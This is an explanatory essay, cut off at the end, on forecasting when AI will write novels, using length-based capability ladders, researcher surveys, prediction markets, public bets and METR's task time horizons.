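# From Essays to Novels: Forecasting AI Progress by the Length of What It Can Write

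## The idea of a ladder from essays to novels

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People often describe their progress by the longest piece of writing a model can complete, whether a sentence, a paragraph, a school essay, a short story or a novel. These tasks form a capability ladder, an ordered list in which completing a later task, or rung, is taken as a sign of more ability than completing an earlier one. The ladder developed informally through blog posts, forum comments and company announcements, and some people now use it to predict when models will reach later rungs.

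One such date comes from a 2025 online argument about a short story on AI and grief, which OpenAI had published and one of its new models had written. One commenter thought the story was bad and estimated how long it would take before a language model wrote a novel worth seeking out. The commenter guessed that such a model was about as far from the models of 2025 as those were from GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. That earlier gap had taken five years to cross. The commenter multiplied by 1.5 to allow for slower progress, which gave seven and a half years, or a date around late 2032.

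The sum is short enough to write out:

years to wait = (remaining gap ÷ last gap) × 5 × slowdown factor

The commenter set the ratio to 1 and the slowdown to 1.5, and offered the result as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It should be judged as one, but each term relies on an unstated assumption that more careful forecasts also make.

### What the 2032 estimate takes for granted

The ratio makes sense only if the gap behind and the gap ahead lie on a single scale of skill at novels, which is doubtful. A model can gain a lot of knowledge, and get much better at following instructions, without coming any closer to writing a novel that this particular reader would enjoy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models on ten areas of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The average rose fast, from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but the profile was "jagged", with good scores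 where a task needs knowledge and critical weakness in long-term memory storage. A novelist has to remember earlier chapters, and the average hides this weakness.

Even if there is a single scale, the commenter had only an impression of how big the remaining step was, and the date depends heavily on it. The same calculation gives roughly the start of 2029 if the remaining step is half the size of the last one, and 2040 if it is twice the size.

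AI developers have one quantity with a proper scale, prediction error. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern, describes how this error falls as a model trains. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to identify each character of text. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the samples sound human for a few sentences at a time. People need about 0.7 bits per character.

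The ladder is hard to use for forecasting because the mistakes that spoil a long story barely change a model's prediction loss, the only number anyone knows how to extrapolate. Gwern estimates that a model with no grasp of "he" and "she" would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than a model with a perfect grasp. Calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead would add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

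Gwern extrapolated it anyway. On the curve that researchers had fitted by 2020, error equals 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>, where C is the computation spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day). This version measures error per chunk of text, so its numbers are not comparable with the bits above. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives an error of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation gives about 1.24. Gwern did not know what such a model could do that GPT-3 could not, and knew of nobody who did. Overall error can fall smoothly even if individual abilities arrive in jumps, because it averages over so many of them.

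The slowdown factor is the least certain of the three terms. With no slowdown, the date moves to 2030, and with progress at double the old rate, it moves to late 2027. Other forecasts don't use a calculation. AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels* (2026), a newsletter post about fiction that a system wrote while its owner slept, predicts "dramatically better" prose in two years, based only on the speed of recent improvement.

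### From words to essays

The early rungs have a fairly clear history. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), advertising coherent paragraphs and samples that held together over "a page or more of text". Staff had picked those samples by hand. Getting a good one took a few tries, and some of the failures described fires burning under water. Even on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, only about half of the samples were reasonable.

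GPT-3 raised the limit on how long generated text could stay coherent but did not remove it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, lists among its weaknesses that samples contradict themselves and lose coherence over "sufficiently long passages", but does not specify a length. Standards for length were modest at the time. *Coherence boosting* (2021) measured "long-range" coherence in GPT-2's output using texts cut off at roughly 150 words.

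By then people were already talking about these models as if they were growing up. A 2020 forum post was titled "Developmental Stages of GPTs". Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, later ranked the models by human age, where others had used the length of their writing. He put GPT-2 at about the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler. A critic writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counted this as the first of Aschenbrenner's leaps of faith.

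School essays became the milestone with ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. The *'GPT non-fiction' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists a 2023 article by Siele on Kenyans who wrote essays for American college students and who said that their income had dropped as ChatGPT took off. Their accounts are evidence of timing, not of how good ChatGPT's essays were. Longer texts were still difficult to generate. In preliminary experiments for *DOC* (2022), a method that steers long stories with detailed outlines, the researchers could hardly get an early chat-era model past 600 or 700 words, and the model tended to summarize the story instead of telling it. They considered GPT-4 better, but not qualitatively so.

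Hobbyists moved on to books anyway. One of them posted *Echoes of Oblivion*, a "33k word novel" by OpenAI's o1 model. In *Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent*, Craft describes work with an AI system on a "meganovel" of a million words or more.

The change is easiest to see in answers OpenAI has published from its models of 2018 to 2025, all to the same request for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient. GPT-1 repeated itself about the idea of being killed. GPT-2 ignored the toaster and produced what look like instructions for some other writing exercise. The 2021 model began an actual story, in which the toaster wakes to the sound of a voice. This progress doesn't count as moving up the ladder, because every story was supposed to be 50 words long.

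### Who uses it, and why

Most adults have written a school essay, and most can imagine how much work a novel would take, but a score of 86.4 on a standard language model exam means nothing to them. Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* jokingly put the benchmarks aside in favor of "completely subjective personal judgements" by untrained people, and gave models from several years the same prompts.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also uses the novel as a milestone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines the "powerful AI" that worries him partly by its ability to "write extremely good novels", which he lists between proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. Surveys have asked AI researchers in what year they expect the first AI bestseller. People who produce AI fiction also judge their output by length. According to the *Hyperstition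 progress report*, from a project that generates novels as moral examples for AI systems, good prompting can make short pieces hard to tell from human work, but signs of machine writing start to show at novel length.

### Words, tokens and the size of a book

Models read and write in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. *NovelQA* (2024), a reading test on whole novels, uses a typical conversion of 50,000 words to about 67,000 tokens.

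School essays have no standard length, but 500 to 1,000 words is a reasonable working figure. For fiction, the most precise length limits come from the *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* of SFWA, an American association of science fiction and fantasy writers. The table lists these limits, converted to tokens at the usual rate.

| Form | Words | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| School essay | 500 to 1,000 | 700 to 1,300 |
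| Short story | under 7,500 | under 10,000 |
| Novelette | 7,500 to 17,499 | 10,000 to 23,000 |
| Novella | 17,500 to 39,999 | 23,000 to 53,000 |
| Novel | 40,000 or more | 53,000 or more |
| Series | no limit | 1.3 million per million words |

By these rules *Echoes of Oblivion* is a novella. Real works also vary a good deal in length within each category. Two collections of short stories in *Spoiler Alert* (2026) average 1,411 and 2,612 words, whereas the stories from published books in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) average about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words. Most novels are well over the minimum length. The 600 recent ones in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) average 121,000 tokens, about 91,000 words, and the longest has 397,000 tokens. An ordinary novel is therefore about ninety times as long as a long school essay. Series are longer still. *NarrativeWorldBench*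 (Mann, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on serial audio drama, where a story can run for 200 to 800 episodes, and reports that even the leading models fail there.

How much of this a model can handle depends on two settings. The context window is the most text it can take into account at once. The output limit is the most it will produce in a single response, and is usually much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* had a window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 16,384, so it could take in an average novel and reply with a novelette. Two leading models of 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, have windows of about a million tokens and output limits of 128,000, enough for an average novel in one response. That response would cost about six dollars at list price.

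A context window long enough to hold a book does not guarantee that a model can write one. The model in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) was trained with a context of 256,000 tokens, but its longest outputs still ended in a "repetition spiral" from which it never recovered.

Many people therefore use a harness, which is software that splits a job into steps, stores notes and drafts, and calls the model repeatedly. The harness in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) includes a record of the story's state, a rule for updating that record, and tools for the model. Craft has the AI write each chapter from a beat sheet, a list of what has to happen in it. When a book is written this way, it is hard to say how much of the progress from essays to novels is due to the model, the software, or whoever planned the chapters.

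Training matters as well. After its initial training on large text collections, a model can only continue a text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, from different stages of this process. The researchers gave the earliest version the opening of a story to continue and told the later ones that they were fiction writers. Post-training narrowed the range of themes, emotions and styles. OpenAI described fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it further on a chosen set of examples, with Amazon reviews so that it would write reviews with a given star rating. The model in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* learned from public-domain books. It had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and beat much larger general-purpose models on the researchers' own measure of writing quality. A newer,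 bigger and more helpful assistant can evidently be a worse storyteller, which makes it harder to read the ladder as a record of general progress.

### Order, checking and pace

A forecast from the ladder needs the rungs to be in the right order, and there is some evidence against the seemingly obvious assumption that a novel is harder to write than an essay. *A decomposition of book structure through ousiometric fluctuations in cumulative word-time* (2022) tracked the sense of power and danger in books' vocabulary from beginning to end and found swings that lasted a few thousand words, about the length of a chapter, however long the book was. If a novel is a chain of chapter-sized blocks, a model that can write one good chapter may be close to writing a good novel. But a short story usually centers on one conflict, while a novel has to sustain several characters and themes at once, so it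 may be a different kind of work. *AutoFiction*, a platform that hosts 41 AI-generated books and collects readers' comments on them, is based on the premise that tests on short pieces provide little evidence about whole books. The same doubt applies to time horizons, which measure a task by how long skilled people need to do it.

People also have to be able to tell when a model has reached a rung. Counting words measures a novel's length, but not whether it is worth going out of one's way to read. The 2025 commenter thought the AI's story resembled *This Is How You Lose the Time War*, a successful human novel from 2019, and disliked both. The resemblance had not occurred to another participant who had read the novel. Another view in the discussion was that quality matters little for selling fiction, and that the model could already write endless vampire romances. Even given the same books,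 these readers would not agree on the year in which AI reached the novel.

The output limit rose almost eightfold between GPT-5.2 Chat and GPT-6 Astra, which appears on a chart of length against time as a jump from novelettes to novels. But a company can raise this limit without improving the model's prose, so a forecaster who wants a rate of progress needs a measure of writing that doesn't depend on such settings.

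## Forecasts of AI essays, bestsellers and prize-winning books

Most people who forecast AI writing predict when a model will earn a high grade for an essay, reach the New York Times bestseller list or write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. None of these milestones depends on a model's output limit. The forecasts go back to 2016, so several of the predicted dates have passed.

### The surveys of AI researchers

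In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports their forecasts of 2026 for high-school essays and 2049 for a bestselling book.

Later surveys reused the questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) prints the wording. The lower milestone was an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. The higher milestone was "a novel or short story good enough to make it" onto the New York Times bestseller list. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, even if none wanted to.

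The bestseller milestone has no minimum length, since a short story would count. The work also doesn't have to become a bestseller, so a model could reach the milestone with an unpublished manuscript, and a forecaster can't settle the question by checking the bestseller list.

Grace repeated the survey between June and August 2022, with 738 respondents, and the dates changed a good deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the median answers from the two rounds. In 2016 the median respondent expected the essay in 2023 and the bestseller in 2046. In 2022 the answers were 2025 and 2032. (The last of these happens to match the back-of-the-envelope date for a novel worth seeking out, though that was a different milestone.)

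Alexander's dates for 2016 are three years earlier than the published ones, probably because he and Grace's team combined the answers differently. He takes the median, while in the later rounds Grace's team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The team also asked half the respondents a different kind of question, such as how likely a task was to be feasible within ten years, and people asked this way give systematically later dates.

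The 2016 respondents put 23 years between the essay and the bestseller by either method, while the 2022 respondents put seven. Researchers had seen GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the meantime, but no model had reached either milestone, so nobody had measured the actual gap. If the essay arrived in 2023, the bestseller would follow in 2046 by the 2016 panel's estimate and in 2030 by the 2022 panel's, which makes these gaps a poor basis for extrapolating from one milestone to the next.

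The third round took place in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and drew 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two. Each person saw four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the forecasts, the essay is the second-earliest milestone, just after simple Python code, and the bestseller has at least an even chance of being achieved by 2033.

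Forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved a year earlier on average. The date for writing a bestseller moved later, by more than the date for any other task on the same chart. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't seem to be the reason, because researchers from the old and new venues gave bestseller dates only about 0.4 years apart. Perhaps reading some of ChatGPT's fiction had made respondents more pessimistic.

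### How the essay forecasts turned out

Alexander judged that AI reached the essay milestone in 2023, though he admitted that such grading is hard and subjective. By that date, the median forecast from the 2016 survey was exactly right, the published forecast of 2026 was three years late, and the median from the 2022 survey was two years late. The later panel did worse even though it had six more years of evidence and answered only a few months before ChatGPT came out.

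The essay question has a loophole. A plagiarism detector checks for copied passages, but a language model can write an essay without copying. The question left out AI detectors, which estimate how much of a text a model wrote, so an essay that a teacher's AI detector flagged in 2023 would still have met the milestone. But language models could clearly write a decent history essay by then, and no forecaster who gave a date for this was wildly wrong.

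The researchers seem to have shown less foresight. The 2022 panel predicted that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine milestones, eight of them before the start of the panel's 90% confidence range. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

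Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds about right. The 2016 forecasts put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50. If he is right, the 30-year forecast for a bestseller mostly reflected how hard the task sounded, and the seven-year forecast for an essay was a stock answer that happened to give the right year. The essay forecast's apparent accuracy is therefore little evidence that the same people could predict when AI will write a novel.

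### Predictions for 2023 to 2025

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made bolder predictions in the spring of 2023. He gave better-than-even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books. He also predicted that the best humans would still write better novels, though much more slowly. The predictions accompanied a scale that ranks AI systems by how long human experts take to do the tasks on which the systems can match them. Ngo guessed that most of the predictions would come true in closer to two years, but he added nine months because other people would apply different standards.

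The publishable books in Ngo's forecast would be 50,000 words long, which makes them novels under the SFWA rules. He was therefore predicting that AI would write novels a publisher could accept, but none as good as the best. The two predictions are consistent because publishers accept many books that fall short of the best.

Ngo didn't name an award for the short stories, so on a literal reading a win in a small local contest would be enough, though few people would find it impressive. A possible case from a much better-known contest, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, came in May 2026. Charles (2026), in *Your Favorite New Thriller Might Have Been Written by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AI detectors rated the Caribbean regional winner as 100% machine-written. The story's author stands by the work and says that he dictates to speech-to-text software for health reasons. The publisher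 of *Granta*, which printed the story, also put it through a detector, and the result was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The case is evidence for Ngo's forecast only if the detectors are right. Ngo would then have been right about the ability and at most a few months out on the date, because the story was written before it was judged.

"Publishable" is even looser. Anyone can publish a book on Amazon, and The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) cites a finding that about half the books published in 2025 and sold there contained AI-generated text. By that standard, Ngo's prediction was safe. A stricter standard is that a major publisher wants the book, and the best evidence on that comes from two novels that publishers wanted and then dropped.

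One is Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, which came out in February 2025 and was then picked up by Hachette for the United Kingdom. According to Charles, a detection tool rated it 78% AI-generated, and Hachette canceled the planned American release and discontinued the British edition. Ballard denied using AI and said an editor had. The other is Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Fourteen publishers bid for the American rights, The Week reports, and an imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July 2026 after Falade's agents withdrew their support over concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research.

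Publishers clearly thought both books publishable, but who wrote them is still disputed, and Ngo didn't specify how to count a text written partly by a human and partly by a machine. His prediction about the best human novelists was probably correct, but he didn't say who would compare the books or how. A generous judge who accepts any prize and any publisher would probably count all three predictions as correct. If the judge instead required an undisputed AI author and a well-known prize or publisher, only the prediction about human novelists would count.

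*A Tentative Timeline of The Near Future* (2022) predicted an AI-written New York Times bestseller in 2024. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), the same writer gave this prediction a D+. The writer knew of no such book but called the prediction a close miss, because they thought it implausible that every author on the 2024 lists had worked without AI help. That judgment is generous, since helping with a bestseller is a much lower standard than writing one.

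The same list predicted that in 2023 AI would write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of prompting or less. The writer gave this prediction an A+, citing *Death of an Author*, a novella supposedly more than 95% written by ChatGPT. *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (Marche, 2023) describes the plan for the experiment as a book of about 25,000 words, with 95% of the text computer-generated. A commenter objected that a human author had guided the text over several months, which is very different from giving the AI a page of instructions. The objection seems right, and an A+ is too high.

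A commenter also proposed a better test. Entrants would build whatever system they liked, and the judges would then give them a plot outline. Each entrant would have an hour to turn the outline into a one-page prompt, from which the system would write a hundred-page novel. Another commenter wanted fully automatic entries, each using at least $1,000 worth of tokens, with the results put on sale. Both proposals would set in advance how much a human may do, which the predictions leave open.

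### What the prediction markets expect

Forecasting sites have the advantage that someone eventually has to declare an answer. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records. Its question *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times...* (2022) is about the date of the first AI-generated bestseller. The table shows three readings.

| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
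|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 20 October 2029 | January 2027 to January 2036 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 17 March 2029 | November 2026 to March 2034 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 25 October 2029 | March 2027 to March 2035 |

The median forecast moved seven months earlier and then back. Only one more person joined the 98 forecasters over that time, so the stability may reflect a lack of interest as much as a settled view. The range is also wide. In October 2025 the forecasters still gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen after March 2035.

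A companion question, Metaculus' *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times...* (2020), asks whether this will happen before 2030. The forecast was 65% in December 2024 and 52% in October 2025. Part of this fall may be a correction, because the other question's median date of October 2029 implies a chance only slightly above 50%. The two forecasts were therefore inconsistent in 2024 and consistent a year later. Still, forecasters became less confident during a year in which models improved.

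*Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025), a Stanford workshop on forecasting, asked groups to score the claim that an AI-written novel would be on the New York Times bestseller list by 2028. The first piece of evidence on the handout was the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, from around 5,000 tokens in 2019 to 10 million in 2025. A larger window removes one obstacle to writing a novel, but it doesn't help the novel become a bestseller.

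Manifold, where people bet with play money, ran a market with an earlier deadline. In *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the...*, people bet on whether such a book would make the New York Times list before the end of 2025. The price had fallen to 3% by mid-December, and the market resolved NO.

The creator's rules make this result narrower than it sounds, because the book had to come with a public claim that an AI had written it. A book published under Al Gore's name would count if Gore announced that an AI wrote it. A book that a human wrote using AI as an editor would not count, but one whose human editor said that an AI wrote it and that they had cut some passages would. A bestseller that an AI had secretly written would not count. One trader bet on YES, expecting that some book would make the claim whether or not it was true.

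By April 2026 Manifold had a whole family of such markets, and they are hard to reconcile with one another. The page for Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book by...* lists these:

| Market | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A novel from a "Big Five" publisher turns out to be AI-written by 2028 | 95% |
| AI can write a passable novel before 2028 | 75% |
| At least five purely AI-written books reach the New York Times fiction list before 2031 | 39% |
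| An AI writes a bestselling work of fiction entirely by itself by April 2028 | 32% |
| Year in which an AI-written book first becomes a bestseller | 2033 |

If one of the five largest publishers is almost certain to release an AI-written novel, the chance that AI can write a passable one should be at least as high. Traders must be taking "written by an AI" to allow much human work in one case and none in the other. Prices in small markets can also be wrong, but the word "entirely" probably explains much of the drop from 95% to 32%.

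Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims...* (2024) asks when the newspaper will run an article that it acknowledges is 100% AI-written. In November 2025, the 15 forecasters gave 49% to 2026 or 2027, 23% to 2028 or 2029, and about 20% to 2030 or later. Models have been able to write articles of newspaper length for years, so the forecasters were predicting what editors would do. Their median is only about two years before the one for a bestselling book, though an article and a book would be much further apart on a scale of ability.

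### The bet on Pulitzer-caliber books

The most ambitious of these forecasts backed by money is a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage has to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even.

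Three of the tasks concern books or literary prose. AI must read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text. It must write short biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without inventing facts. It must also write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", with little or no human involvement. The list also includes Oscar-caliber screenplays. The two men class the books and the screenplays among four tasks at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do.

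Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails two of the tasks. Those two could be books and screenplays, but then AI would have to manage everything else on the list, including Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Readers may therefore learn little about novels from the final result unless the judges publish a ruling on each task.

The terms are better than most. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, which may take months. The test is whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a model doesn't fail just because nobody has asked it for a book. A book doesn't have to win an actual prize. The judges have broad discretion over "caliber", which is still a matter of taste. The deadline is more than a year away.

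Dario Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI includes the ability to write "extremely good novels," which is about as demanding a standard. Anyone who predicts powerful AI in Amodei's sense is also predicting such novels, often without saying so, though the definition itself is not a forecast. Amodei has no panel to decide which novels are extremely good.

### What a place on the bestseller list measures

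Most of the forecasts for works longer than an essay use the New York Times bestseller list, because it is public and comes out every week. But the list ranks books by sales, which depend on much besides the writing. In April 2026, according to *What is happening to publishing?* (2026), the top hardcover novel sold 105,396 copies. It was the sequel to a bestseller, so many of its buyers had been waiting for it. The top non-fiction title sold 13,468. An AI-written work of non-fiction could therefore reach first place with about an eighth of the novel's sales, and it would count for the Metaculus and Manifold questions, which require only a "book". A famous name on the cover, or the novelty of an AI author, might be enough to sell that many copies.

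A bigger difficulty is that few authors disclose their use of AI. One exception is the 2023 poetry collection *I Am Code*, for which Amazon lists an OpenAI model as an author. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels and found none that disclosed whether it contained AI text. Authors have good reason to keep quiet about using AI after what happened to Ballard and Falade.

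The first AI bestseller may already exist without anyone being able to prove it. The leading candidate is *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe. Annabaa's *The First AI-Written Novel Enters the Bestseller Lists?*, an Arabic version of an article from The Atlantic, reports that the book spent months on USA Today's bestseller list and that Simon & Schuster paid seven figures for it and its sequel. Researchers who ran it through an AI detector concluded that a model had written a substantial part. Wolfe denies this, and fans on TikTok have taken her side, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026).

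Whether *Daggermouth* counts depends on the rules of each question. It fails Manifold's test because nobody involved claims that an AI wrote it. It would be a poor fit for a question about books written entirely by AI, even if the detector is right. But the survey researchers only asked whether AI could write something good enough for the list. If a model wrote most of *Daggermouth*, AI may have reached that milestone more than 20 years before the first panel's forecast of 2049.

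Forecasts of when AI would write a passable essay were about right or somewhat too late, while forecasts of an AI bestseller were too early in the cases where the date has passed. The two bestseller forecasts that failed, for 2024 and 2025, are weak evidence about how well models write, so they do little to show that the step from essays to novels is longer than people expected. A teacher can grade an essay without knowing who wrote it, but most of the bestseller forecasts come true only if thousands of people buy the book and its author admits that AI wrote it.

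| Forecast | Rung | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | High-school essay | 2026 (median answer 2023) | Reached in 2023, by Alexander's grading |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Bestselling book | 2049 (median answer 2046) | Open |
| 2022 survey, medians from Alexander | High-school essay | 2025 | Reached two years early |
| 2022 survey, medians from Alexander | Bestselling novel or story | 2032 | Open |
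| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Bestselling novel or story | By 2033 | Open |
| *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* | Book with a mostly consistent plot | 2023 | Self-graded A+, disputed |
| *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* | New York Times bestseller | 2024 | Missed, self-graded D+ |
| Ngo, 2023 | Award-winning short stories | End of 2025 | Depends on the award; disputed winner in 2026 |
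| Ngo, 2023 | Publishable 50,000-word books | End of 2025 | Met if self-publishing counts, otherwise disputed |
| Ngo, 2023 | Best humans still ahead at novels | End of 2025 | Probably right, no agreed test |
| Manifold | Bestseller with a public claim of AI authorship | End of 2025 | Resolved NO |
| Marcus and Brundage | Pulitzer-caliber books | End of 2027 | Open |
| Potts, claim for discussion | AI-written novel on the New York Times list | By 2028 | Open |
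| Metaculus | First AI-generated New York Times bestseller | October 2029 (median) | Open |

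## Whether a longer text is a harder task

Length alone is easy for a program to produce, although the ladder as a whole is based on the assumption that a longer text is harder to write, and most of these forecasts put the essay years before the bestseller. Each November since 2013, programmers have written code that generates a 50,000-word novel, a challenge called National Novel Generation Month, or NaNoGenMo. Darius Kazemi, an author and programmer, started it as a counterpart to National Novel Writing Month, in which people draft a manuscript of that length themselves. By 2019, according to Publishers Weekly, NaNoGenMo had produced around 400 novels and nearly 45 million words. That averages more than 110,000 words per book, which is longer than the average recent novel.

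The programs can be simple. For one entry from 2018, a pair of programs rewrote an Oz novel in a mixture of Valley Girl talk and the mock Swedish of a chef from The Muppet Show. A loop that prints the same word 50,000 times would also reach the required length, which is 10,000 words more than SFWA's minimum for a novel. Kazemi said it was easy to hold a reader's attention with generated text for 500 or even 1,000 words, and very difficult after that. So few people would have wanted to read more than an essay's worth of these novel-length books.

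### Working time as a measure of difficulty

A better measure might be how long a skilled person needs to do the job. Richard Ngo's predictions for 2025 came with a scale of this kind, called t-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and t for an amount of time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. Ngo gave examples:

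| Time t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Writing short articles or blog posts |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, summarizing books |
| 1 month | Writing large software applications, supervising large projects |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems had reached one second, were close to one minute and were a couple of years away from one hour.

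The examples don't include a novel, and it is hard to say where one belongs. National Novel Writing Month participants try to draft 50,000 words in a month. Another way to estimate the time is to divide an average novel of about 90,000 words into 90 sections, each as long as a short article. If each section takes an hour, the book takes 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Better writing can take eight times as long for the same number of words, since a day per section, Ngo's figure for an insightful essay, brings the total to about four months.

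Ngo's scale stops at a year because he thinks longer projects, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always decompose into subtasks that don't require the full context. If novels decompose the same way, a model that can write any chapter on request can nearly write a novel. But a model might be able to do every part of a project without knowing what the parts are. Somebody has to decide that the book needs a chapter in which two brothers fall out, and where to put it. Ngo considers coherence over time a very difficult problem, partly because the longer a model works, the further it moves from anything it saw in training.

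### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has turned working time into a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. It then runs each AI agent, meaning a model with software that gives it tools, six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from length:

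P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time, h is the agent's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success, averaged over tasks, is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

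*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

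That week is not directly comparable with the 90 hours of a quickly written novel, so AI may be further from writing one than the gap of little more than one doubling suggests. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether most of them have been done successfully, which is true of few pieces of writing. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled in "messier" environments, such as those without clear feedback. METR scored most of its original tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. A novel would presumably score high as well, since it is hard to tell from half a draft whether the ending will work.

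The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing a good essay is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, so a horizon of a working week probably overstates what the same models can do as writers.

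The horizons are also imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, 31 of the tasks were at least eight hours long, but it had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI had pointed to a similar gap in 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, by asking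 why people were still writing their own emails.

For novels, METR's definition of a task is more useful than its numbers. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) accordingly describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor.

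By this definition, the translated Oz novel is a very short task done many times, because the programs can convert the last page without access to the first. So is a collection of 90 unrelated articles. A novel is a long task only to the extent that its later chapters depend on its earlier ones.

### A constant chance of error

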